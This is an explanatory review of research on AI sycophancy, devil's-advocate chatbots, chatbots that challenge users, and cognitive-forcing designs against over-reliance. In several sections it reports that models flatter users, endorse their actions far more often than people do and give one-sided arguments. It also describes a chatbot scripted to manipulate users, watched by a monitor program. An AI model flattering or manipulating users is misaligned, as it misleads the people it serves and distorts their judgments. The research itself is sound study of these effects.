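People who ask an assistant for help at work usually want to get something done, so research on teams may be a better guide to their situation than research on pupils. Organisational psychologists distinguish disagreement about the content of the work (task conflict) from conflict about personalities or values (relationship conflict), who should do what (process conflict) and rank within the team (status conflict). Many researchers hoped that task conflict would improve performance by making people examine their ideas.

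On average, disagreement doesn't seem to improve team performance. *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (De Wit, 2013) presents a 2012 meta-analysis by De Wit, Greer and Jehn of 116 studies and 8,880 groups. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2026) updated it with about twice as many samples on task conflict. The table gives the correlations between conflict and team performance, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that more conflict always goes with worse performance.

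| Type of conflict | 2012 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Task | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Relationship | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| Process | −0.15 | −0.33 |
| Status | not included | −0.38 |

A correlation of −0.09 is very weak, and it varies widely between settings. Yuan and colleagues estimate that in 80% of settings the correlation for task conflict would lie between −0.48 and 0.30. Both meta-analyses found that task conflict was associated with worse performance where it tended to occur alongside relationship conflict. In de Wit's data, its correlation with performance was slightly positive among top managers, at 0.09, but −0.21 in lower-level teams. The correlation was also more favorable in studies that measured the quality of decisions instead of overall performance.

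How a team handles its disagreements seems to matter at least as much as what the disagreements are about. DeChurch and colleagues (2013) pooled 45 studies of 3,218 teams and found that how teams dealt with conflict explained a further 13% of the variation in performance, after allowing for how much task and relationship conflict they had.

In almost any of these correlations, causation could partly run the other way, because a failing project gives people more to argue about. The studies also measured team performance, and a team might perform badly this month while its members learn something useful. Still, the studies give little reason to expect that more disagreement would improve most people's work. Colleagues at least know the task and usually mean what they say, two advantages that an assistant objecting by default would often lack.

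### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

When an assistant argues against its user because a developer told it to, it is playing devil's advocate, taking a position for the sake of argument. Organisations have long used devil's advocates to stop groups from agreeing too quickly. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth suspected that devil's advocates were a poor substitute for people who really disagreed.

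Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her tests. Participants considered how much compensation someone should receive and believed they were exchanging arguments with others, but the researchers had programmed the others' arguments. Each participant learned on the first ballot that two others also favoured a low sum. For some participants, a third person, B, agreed too. For the rest, B argued for a high sum, using the same arguments whether B believed in it or the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these, separating participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read.

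Assigning a devil's advocate didn't broaden people's thinking as it is supposed to. People who read the assigned arguments mostly thought of further support for the view they already held. The same words led people to think more broadly when they believed that the speaker meant them.

That experiment left participants unsure what the devil's advocate really thought, which may be why the arguments had so little effect. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this by comparing a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that the first advocate really held the assigned position and that the second held the opposite one, but they didn't know what the third believed. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. The sincere dissenter did better than all three devil's advocates.

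People got less from an advocate who had been assigned a position than from someone who disagreed unprompted, even when the advocate agreed with that position. This is much more surprising than that people might discount someone known to believe the opposite of what they are saying. Apparently, an argument loses some of its force when people know that someone asked for it. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that a person who truly believes something different stimulates your own thinking, but that you can't argue with someone who is pretending. Presumably this is partly because someone who is pretending doesn't hold the view you would be trying to change.

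These results create a problem for friction by default. Labelling a staged objection keeps the assistant honest, but it also tells the user that the objection is an exercise. If users respond as Nemeth's participants did, the tenant will think of more reasons why the flatmate is in the wrong. Leaving out the label might make the objection more effective, but the assistant would then be pretending to disagree.

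Staged objections also make it harder for users to recognise the ones an assistant means. Nemeth's results suggest that recognising them may not be enough, because participants who knew that the devil's advocate was sincere still got less from the argument. It would be safer for an assistant to disagree only when its own assessment differs, and to explain what in the plan led to that assessment.

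Questions may not have the same problem, because they don't assert anything. But Nemeth tested arguments, so her results don't show whether questions work better. Her participants were also dealing with other people and, unlike users who choose friction, hadn't asked anyone to oppose them.

The Johnsons' students argued for positions a teacher had assigned them, and they seem to have learned a lot from it. One explanation is that defending an assigned position teaches a person more than hearing someone else defend it. If so, assistants would do better to ask the user to play devil's advocate than to play it themselves.

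### What a chatbot's challenge lacks

Unlike a chatbot, the flatmate has a stake in the quarrel, has feelings about it, and will still be living there when it is over. How much each difference matters depends on what the tenant is supposed to learn.

His stake in the outcome probably matters for both reasoning and social skill. He will defend his position because he wants something, and the tenant has to satisfy him or put up with the consequences. Nemeth's results suggest that people think harder about an objection from someone who means it. But the students in Darnon and colleagues' experiment took prerecorded sentences seriously enough to doubt their own answers. They thought a person had written the sentences, so the effect may have depended on their belief in a real opponent, which an honest assistant can't encourage.

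The flatmate's feelings seem to matter much less for reasoning. The Geneva children were strangers to each other, and the experimenters kept the mood playful. When people feel an opponent is threatening their competence, they tend to defend themselves and learn less. An assistant could even have an advantage here, since the tenant can admit to it that "three weeks" was an exaggeration without losing face in front of the flatmate. But other people's feelings are a large part of learning to deal with people. The tenant can't learn to notice when a remark has hurt someone by arguing with an assistant that stays patient whatever they type.

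People can also learn to reason better without repairing a relationship afterwards. The Geneva pairs had no relationship to repair, and they didn't even need to reach a solution immediately. In ordinary life, though, disagreements have lasting consequences. De Wit found that even task conflict was associated with lower trust, with a correlation of −0.45. People who argue with a flatmate about rent may need to apologise or let a grievance go, but they can end an argument with a chatbot by closing the window and starting again. Cheng told Stanford that she worries people will "lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations". If they do, the ability to make up after a quarrel seems especially vulnerable, because an assistant gives them so little occasion to use it. None of the experiments described here measured that ability.

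### Practising a conflict with an AI

An assistant can also play the other person in a quarrel. The tenant could practise the conversation with a simulated flatmate before having it with the real one. The user has to do the arguing, and because they chose the exercise and know the opponent is acting, the assistant isn't pretending to hold a view.

*Rehearsal* (2023) describes a system that lets users rehearse a conflict with a simulated person. It generates that person's replies using a theory that divides what people say in a conflict into three strategies. People can appeal to power ("Pay by Friday or I'm telling the landlord"), to rights ("The lease says the 1st") or to interests ("I need to cover the rent by Friday. When do your wages come in?"). Users can go back and try a different response to see where it leads, and they get feedback on the strategies they used.

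To test it, the researchers had 40 people go through a conflict with a confederate, a person working for the experimenters, after their training. Some had practised with *Rehearsal*, while the others had studied lecture material on the same theory. Nobody had help from the AI during the conflict. Those who had practised used competitive strategies, such as threats, 67% less on average and cooperative ones twice as often. This is better evidence than most, because it comes from an unaided test against a human being. But the confederate was playing a part, and the researchers didn't check whether people handled their own quarrels any better afterwards.

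*IMBUE* (2024) separates the effect of practice from the effect of feedback. The researchers randomly assigned 86 people to practise difficult conversations with a simulated partner, either with or without feedback on what they were writing. The system draws on dialectical behaviour therapy, a psychotherapy that includes training in how to make and refuse requests without damaging relationships. The researchers built it with data from crowdworkers and from clinicians who practise the therapy.

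Practice alone made people more confident and reduced their negative emotions about the situation. Those who also got feedback improved more on both measures and became better at the skills the therapy teaches. So an AI that only plays a difficult flatmate may leave someone feeling readier for the conversation without making them as skilled at it as they could be. The feedback comes from a coach whose role is to help the user succeed, which the real flatmate is unlikely to do.

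People could become more skilled at one kind of conversation by practising another, but they seemed to gain confidence and calm only about the situation they had rehearsed. The tenant could learn to make a clear request by practising on a simulated boss who won't approve a holiday, but would probably have to rehearse the rent conversation itself to feel less angry about the rent.

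## What agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots do to their users

Most people who bring a quarrel to an assistant probably want advice rather than practice. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 68% had asked an AI for advice and 33% had used one as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though the survey can't show whether AI made them lonely or lonely people turned to AI. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so most could still take the same quarrel to somebody they know.

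With this many users, an assistant's manner could matter even if it changes each person only slightly. Several groups of researchers have therefore randomly assigned people to an agreeable chatbot or an alternative and compared them afterwards. What the results show depends on the alternative. If people are less willing to apologise after talking to an agreeable chatbot than after talking to a critical one, agreement may have reduced their willingness or criticism may have increased it. Researchers need a third group, which talked to a neutral chatbot or to none, to tell which. All sides already want flattery removed, so the case for friction needs evidence that challenging people does them more good than answering them plainly.

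### How often chatbots take the user's side

The often-quoted figure that AI models endorse users' actions 49% more often than people do comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the study that Perry's commentary in *Science* accompanied. The researchers gave three sets of prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. The first set contained 3,027 requests for advice on personal and social matters. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

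The figure in "49% more often" is a difference in percentage points, although it sounds like a relative increase and Scientific American reported that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm a user's point of view. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 87% of the time on average. That is 48 points higher and more than twice as often, whereas a relative increase of 48% would have brought the rate only to 58%. On the Reddit posts, the human figure is zero because the researchers had picked posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with those writers 51% of the time, which can't be expressed as a relative increase on zero. Stanford University explains that the published figure is an average over these two sets, and 49 is close to the average of 48 and 51.

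These percentages leave out replies that neither endorsed the action nor objected to it. A typical model's replies gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, so the 87% describes only that minority. In a preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) add that the human answers came from professional columnists and the highest-voted Reddit replies. These people may well be blunter than a friend would be.

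In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied the arguments a chatbot gives, rather than its verdict. They wrote 60 opening messages in which a user describes a decision and mentions which way they are leaning, and sent them to 54 models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Among models released since 2024, newer ones are not clearly more or less one-sided than older ones.

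### After a quarrel

Cheng and her team next tested how agreement affects people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants each imagined having behaved badly in one of four disputes taken from Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends. In another experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI for eight rounds. The table shows how ratings after agreement differed from ratings after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

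| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The differences were smaller for real disputes, perhaps because people could rely on their own memories as well as the chatbot's opinion. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

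The tone of the reply and its supposed author made little difference to these judgments. People trusted a reply more when they thought a human had written it, but agreement swayed them just as much when they knew it came from an AI. The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be why they swayed people. Agreement also swayed people more if they considered their adviser objective. Participants often described the agreeable AI as "fair" or "honest" when it had only echoed them.

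All three experiments compared agreement with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because they found that people often took a neutral reply as approval. The messages could therefore mean that three-quarters of people would have apologised without any advice and agreement dissuaded a third of them, or that half would have apologised anyway and criticism persuaded half of the rest.

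In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment where 1,099 people had conversations about conflicts. For the neutral chatbot, GPT-4o first wrote a reply without any instruction to take sides, and a second pass removed any approval. After a single conversation, people who had used the agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person in the conflict more than those who had used the neutral one, and they were no worse at seeing that person's perspective.

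This suggests that criticism caused at least some of the difference in Cheng's experiments. It isn't proof, because someone who thinks both sides behaved badly can blame the other person and still be willing to apologise. If people read neutral replies as approval, the neutral chatbot may also have had some of the same effect as the agreeable one, and comparing the two would hide the harm from both.

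Even if the criticism did help, it may not count as friction. In the imagined disputes, the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. Someone who asks whether they behaved badly should be told plainly and honestly if they did. These two experiments therefore support honesty at least as much as they support challenging people by default.

In the real conflicts, by contrast, nobody had established who was at fault. The researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly minor disputes, and the critical AI disapproved of the user's behaviour anyway. Some participants who became more willing to apologise may have had little to apologise for. Greater willingness to make amends is usually a good sign, but a chatbot that encourages it by blaming every user will sometimes blame the wrong person. For example, it might lead the tenant whose three polite requests got no reply to apologise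 for sending a fourth.

### Three weeks of advice

People who use an assistant for advice tend to come back, so the effects of one conversation may be a poor guide to the effects of many. Ibrahim's team randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those given a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, each at least seven turns long. They chose from 16 topics, each about something possibly unwise that the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or going without sleep. The challenging chatbot was the neutral one with a hidden exchange added at the start of the conversation, in which the user appeared to ask it to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

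Over the three weeks, people with the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (an effect size of 0.20). They didn't spend less time with others. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

The researchers think the agreeable chatbot had raised people's expectations. With the neutral chatbot, people felt 0.56 points more understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI. With the agreeable chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and a statistical analysis linked this narrower gap to the drop in satisfaction. The researchers didn't vary the gap itself, so their explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

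Shorter experiments by the same team point in a similar direction. In one, 228 people said they valued understanding and recognition much more from those close to them than from an AI. But when another 391 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot, those with the agreeable version felt more understood and recognized by it than those with the neutral version, though they rated its practical advice no higher. In a third experiment, 592 people named someone they would normally turn to with a problem and then discussed one with a chatbot. After talking to the agreeable one, they expected to have to work harder to make that person understand (an effect size of 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26).

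This last result bears on Perry's argument, which depends on the premise that assistants replace conversations with friends. An agreeable assistant does seem to make users slightly less interested in such conversations than a neutral one does, so a developer could remove that part of the problem by removing the flattery. The tenant who gets an accurate draft without praise may still want to ask a friend what she thinks of it.

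Several harms that people might fear didn't appear. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the agreeable one had practically no effect (an effect size of 0.01) on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. It didn't make people feel less understood by others or rate themselves more favourably against the average person. Emotional well-being was about the same with all three chatbots. The fall in social satisfaction calls for some caution, because satisfaction was one of the study's exploratory measures, while humility was one of its main ones.

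It is also unclear how satisfied people would have been without any chatbot, because the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, and the questions about satisfaction were in the surveys between them. The neutral chatbot may have made people slightly happier with their friends, for instance by describing the friends' side of things.

The group with the challenging chatbot is the most interesting for the question of friction, but the paper reports the least about it. Ibrahim and her co-authors wanted to isolate the effect of agreement, so their planned tests compare the other groups with the agreeable one. The main paper doesn't directly compare the challenging and neutral chatbots. People felt more certain of their views after talking to the agreeable chatbot than after talking to the challenging one, while the agreeable and neutral chatbots didn't differ significantly.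 Challenge may therefore leave people slightly less certain than neutrality does. But a significant difference in one comparison and an insignificant one in the other don't show that the challenging and neutral chatbots differ from each other.

In most other respects, the neutral and challenging chatbots seem to have performed alike. People felt worse and less understood after talking to either one than after talking to the agreeable chatbot. They also found the conversation less helpful and were less inclined to follow the advice. That advice was probably better in one way, since it was less self-centred and more considerate of others than the agreeable chatbot's.

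About 16% of participants with a chatbot failed to complete all 12 conversations, with no significant difference between the agreeing, neutral and challenging versions. But the researchers paid participants and gave them a $10 bonus for finishing, so the result is weak evidence of whether challenge would drive away users who can switch to a competitor for free.

### Opinions and decisions

Political arguments are a cleaner test of challenge because researchers can measure a person's opinion before and after. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, participants talked to GPT-4o about gun control. One group used a version instructed to validate their views,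 another used a version instructed to question those views and open them up to alternatives, and a third used the ordinary model. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The control group lets us separate the effect of agreement from that of challenge. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot made people's opinions more extreme by 2.68 percentage points, while the challenging one made them less extreme by 2.28. The agreeable chatbot also made people 4.04 points more certain, and the challenging one made them less certain. These changes are small, but they followed a single short conversation about subjects on which most Americans have already heard plenty of arguments. The ordinary chatbot didn't make opinions significantly more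 extreme, which surprised the researchers.

Talking to the agreeable chatbot also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. In a study of three weeks of personal advice, Ibrahim's team found no such effect when people compared themselves with the average person, and only a weak sign of one when they compared themselves with people they knew.

Conlon and Schwardmann had about 1,500 people each make ten decisions, out of a set of 30 that economists often study. In one, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount they sent would double, but had a 10% chance of getting lost. Participants first said whether they leaned towards sending a substantial amount or towards sending little or nothing. Then they either discussed the decision with a chatbot for up to four minutes or decided straight away. Other tasks included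 dividing savings between a safe account and the stock market, forecasting a company's earnings and working out a tax bill.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and imitated an ordinary consumer assistant. It was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. If users had simply followed it, those with opposite leanings would have ended up further apart.

Talking to the chatbot moved the two camps closer together. Without a chatbot, their final choices were 1.028 standard deviations apart on average. The chatbot lowered the choices of people who leaned towards the higher option by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people who leaned towards the lower one by 0.103, so the gap shrank by 0.216, or about a fifth. It shrank about as much in moral decisions as in others. Conlon and Schwardmann had described the experiment to 249 researchers and asked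 them to predict the result on the assumption that the chatbot was sycophantic. About 82% expected the gap to widen.

A likely explanation is that even a biased adviser can tell people something new. Someone who leans towards keeping the $3 has probably already thought of the reasons for keeping it, so hearing them again adds little. The 38% of arguments on the other side may include one they had missed. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the chatbot, which supports this explanation. The chatbot's arguments also made a difference, which suggests that the conversations did more than give people longer to think.

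The researchers showed this with a more sycophantic version that had one added instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The share of supporting arguments rose to 77%, and the two camps' choices ended up about as far apart as without a chatbot. This version reduced errors less than the ordinary one did, though the difference was not always significant. The extra agreement therefore cancelled much of the benefit of advice, while making people more certain that they had chosen well.

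Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) reports a similar view from the Financial Times' data editor, who argued that AIs tend to move their users towards mainstream opinion. But ordinary chatbots don't always broaden people's thinking. Conlon and Schwardmann cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) as evidence that AI can strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That study used a puzzle from 1960 in which people try to discover the rule behind a sequence of three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6. Somebody who guesses "numbers going up by two" can keep finding examples that fit without noticing that the real rule is "ascending numbers". An assistant that keeps supplying examples that match their guess won't give them the counterexample they need.

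### Which chatbot people prefer

In Cheng's experiments, people rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher for quality than the critical ones, and said they were more likely to return to the adviser who gave them. They also had more trust in an agreeable AI's competence and integrity. Rathje's participants preferred agreeable chatbots to challenging ones too. They saw the agreeable ones as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. An assistant that challenges people may therefore lose some of the credibility it needs to change their minds.

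Ibrahim and her colleagues asked a further 500 people to try all three styles, unlabelled and in random order, and pick the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the agreeable chatbot. They tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Neither the neutral nor the challenging chatbot attracted more than about a quarter of people, and the reported test statistic implies a gap of only about five percentage points between them. Developers who have already given up flattery may therefore lose little more popularity by adding challenge.

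Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for extra agreement. On five-point scales, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, a marginally significant difference. These differences are tiny. The choice of model mattered more, as people were about five percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o.

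These findings are consistent if people like some agreement but not an unlimited amount. Cheng and Rathje compared agreement with opposition, and people preferred agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the level of agreement in current products with a higher one, and people slightly preferred the current level. The purpose of the conversation probably matters too. Someone who can earn $3 by getting a forecast right has a reason to want good information, whereas someone upset about a friend may mostly want to feel understood. In the decision experiment, people were keener to consult the chatbot on tasks with a correct answer than on others, and less keen on moral ones.

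Ibrahim's team conclude that letting users choose a style is unlikely to protect them from sycophancy, which counts against friction on request. But their participants chose after three turns with each chatbot, and said only which conversation they wanted to continue. People might answer differently if asked in advance how an assistant should treat them when they are angry.

### What challenge adds

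The four studies disagree partly because they used different comparisons. The table shows the main ones.

| Study | Subject | Agreement compared with | Challenge or criticism compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Quarrels | Criticism | Agreement |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal problems | Neutral answers | Agreement |
| Rathje and colleagues | Politics | A chat about pets | A chat about pets |
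| Conlon and Schwardmann | Decisions, mostly for money | No chat | Not tested |

Agreement looks worst when compared with criticism. Its effects are smaller when the comparison is with neutral answers, and several of them disappear. People who talk to an ordinary, mildly agreeable chatbot about a decision also seem to do slightly better than people who don't talk to a chatbot at all. These findings are compatible, and they are a reason not to assume that every conversation with a sycophantic assistant leaves people worse off than if they had never asked.

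The comparisons don't explain everything, because what a chatbot can contribute also depends on the subject. In the decision experiment, the opening message described the problem in full, so the chatbot could point out something the participant had overlooked. When the tenant complains about the flatmate, only the flatmate knows the facts that might change the tenant's mind, so an agreeable assistant has nothing similar to point out that would offset its bias towards agreeing. People's opinion of themselves is also at stake in a quarrel, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that agreement could do more harm where ego or identity is involved.

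The amount of agreement matters too. In the political experiments, a chatbot instructed to validate people made their opinions more extreme, while an ordinary one had no clear effect. But unusually high agreement can't explain the results of Cheng's live conversations, because the agreeable AI endorsed users about as often as commercial products did at the time. Ordinary levels of agreement are therefore still a reasonable worry in personal conflicts, though the size of the harm is uncertain.

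There is decent evidence that strong agreement from chatbots does harm. It made political opinions more extreme than a chat about pets did, removed much of the benefit of advice about decisions, and over three weeks left people slightly less satisfied with their friends than neutral answers did. The evidence that challenge helps is much weaker. The political experiments come closest to showing that it does, since a challenging chatbot moderated opinions and an ordinary one didn't make them significantly more extreme.

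Even there, it is hard to say whether people were better off. A less extreme opinion on abortion isn't necessarily more accurate, and someone with good reasons for a firm view gains nothing by becoming less sure of it. Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks would be better suited to testing this, because some have correct answers, but their study didn't include a challenging chatbot.

A neutral chatbot also differs from a plain honest one. Ibrahim's version presented several perspectives and avoided saying whether the user was right, but an honest assistant should tell someone who asks that sleeping four hours a night does matter. Some of what a challenging chatbot adds to a neutral one would therefore already be in a plain honest answer, so even directly comparing challenging and neutral chatbots could overstate the benefit of friction.

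The third political experiment gives some idea of which part of a challenge affects people's opinions. Rathje and his co-authors split both the agreeable and the challenging chatbots into versions that gave people facts about the topic and versions that only validated or disagreed with them. With facts, the agreeable chatbot left opinions more extreme than the challenging one did. Without facts, the two chatbots did not differ in their effect on extremity, so telling people that they were right or wrong did little to their opinions. Validation did, however, explain why people enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more.

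If that holds more widely, an assistant could give people most of the benefit of a challenge by including the relevant facts on the other side, without arguing with them. But this experiment didn't test an ordinary chatbot that set out the facts on both sides, so it remains unclear whether arguing a case changes people's minds any more than explaining it would.

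## Making people think before they accept an answer, and whether they put up with it

An assistant that sets out the facts can also get them wrong. Suppose the tenant pastes in the lease and asks whether they can charge the flatmate a late fee. The assistant says yes, because it has misread a clause that lets the landlord charge one. The tenant could find the mistake by reading the clause but sees no reason to. Researchers call accepting an AI's wrong answer over-reliance. It can happen without flattery, since the tenant had no opinion for the assistant to agree with.

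One proposed remedy is cognitive forcing, which interrupts people during a decision to make them think about an answer before accepting it. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people mostly rely on rules of thumb because careful thought takes effort. With an AI, the rule might be "it's usually right". Explaining each answer often doesn't help, because people tend to take an explanation as a sign of the AI's competence instead of checking it.

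### Commit, wait or ask

Buçinca and colleagues tested three kinds of cognitive forcing in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and gave reasons for them, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

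One design made people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them change it. An assistant could do the same by asking a tenant what they think their lease allows before giving its own reading. If the two readings differ, the tenant has a reason to look at the clause.

Another design made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, in the hope that they would form their own guess and check the suggestion against it. The screen falsely said that the AI was processing the image, so an honest assistant would need to give a different reason for the delay. The last design hid the suggestion until people clicked a button.

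The researchers compared these designs with two that showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and with no AI at all.

| Outcome | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

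The forcing designs made people a quarter less likely to pick the wrong ingredient the AI had chosen, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. When the answer also had to include a replacement ingredient, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which wasn't statistically significant. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another.

Forcing also made almost no difference to overall accuracy, because people became more reluctant to accept good suggestions too, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. If forcing gains 19 points when the AI is wrong and loses 5 when it is right, it improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about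 a fifth of the time. This rough calculation uses rounded figures and ignores that some mistakes do much more harm than others, but it suggests that a fairly accurate assistant shouldn't use forcing on every answer.

This experiment gives limited support to the claim that people dislike the designs that work best, although researchers often cite it as evidence. On five-point scales, people trusted the AI slightly less with forcing (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use it often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They did find the forcing designs more complex. The claim rests mainly on correlations. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust it less and want it less. But someone who has caught an AI making mistakes has a good reason to trust it less, whatever they think of the interruption.

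People who enjoy thinking gained more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient, so forcing still helped people who would rather not think hard, at least with the easier half of the task.

### Forcing people to check longer answers

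Today's assistants often produce a whole document, which takes far longer to check than the name of an ingredient. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, one group answered quiz questions about what the plan assumed. A second group chose the plan's most important step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

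People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than those who considered changes. But neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise, so one exercise may have helped, the other may have done harm, or both. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found instead that looking for assumptions roughly halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no exercise. Because these results conflict, the experiment is poor evidence that forcing works on plans and drafts. People found doing both exercises the most helpful, although it didn't make them significantly more accurate.

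*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested forcing in longer conversations. Its 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A second program monitored the chat. When it only showed a warning as the manipulation happened, people followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% without a warning. The warning had no detectable benefit when people also had to write a reply to it.

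Writing the reply may have used up attention that people needed to examine the chatbot's message, though the researchers didn't measure attention. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. But *AI Watchdog* cites another experiment, on mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing failed to protect people from biased AI advice.

What the effort goes into may matter more. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people did short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and six obstructive ones. One made people draft their own answer before it replied, and another answered only with questions. A third blurred its reply unless the user held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys, which takes both hands and makes copying impractical. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, all six took longer,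 felt like more work and made people feel that the writing was more their own, but only some helped them remember the material.

The same obstacle could help one person and hinder another, depending on how they worked. Obstacles helped when they kept people thinking about what to write, and got in the way when people spent their effort satisfying the rule or managing the interface. Having to hold down four keys to read about a lease presumably hinders most people in this way.

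### Can misleading advice make people more careful?

Some researchers have tried giving people bad advice on purpose, hoping that anyone who notices will examine the question more closely. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 factual claims, such as "Martin Van Buren was the tenth president of the United States." People gave a first answer, could ask for advice, and could then change their answer.

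The advice came in eight styles. The direct style gave the evidence that settled the claim, in this case that Van Buren was the eighth president. One distorting style left out the crucial detail and said only that he was president from 1837 to 1841. Another added absurdities, such as praise for the noble gases' generosity and high social standing. Other styles led people to a wrong interpretation, explained the evidence step by step, or asked Socratic questions.

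On average, accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. It rose significantly even with misleading advice. Final accuracy with the two misleading styles didn't differ significantly from accuracy with the direct style, and Sabouri and colleagues describe it as "no worse".

The data don't support a claim that strong, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. With the crucial detail missing, the odds of a correct final answer were 0.74 times those with direct advice. The reported p-value of 0.11 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.51 to 1.07. If 75% of people answered correctly with direct advice, between 61% and 76% might do so with the detail missing. People did slightly better with the absurd style than with the direct one, again not significantly, but the absurd style still contained the relevant facts.

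The number of claims is a bigger problem than the number of people. Each style came with only five claims, the same five for everybody, so a style could look good because its claims were easy to check. The analysis allowed for differences between people but not between claims. Of the 40 claims, 26 were false, so someone who called every claim false would score 65%, more than people scored before they got any advice. Misleading advice could therefore have raised scores just by making people suspicious. Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge this, and they didn't check whether people noticed the distortions.

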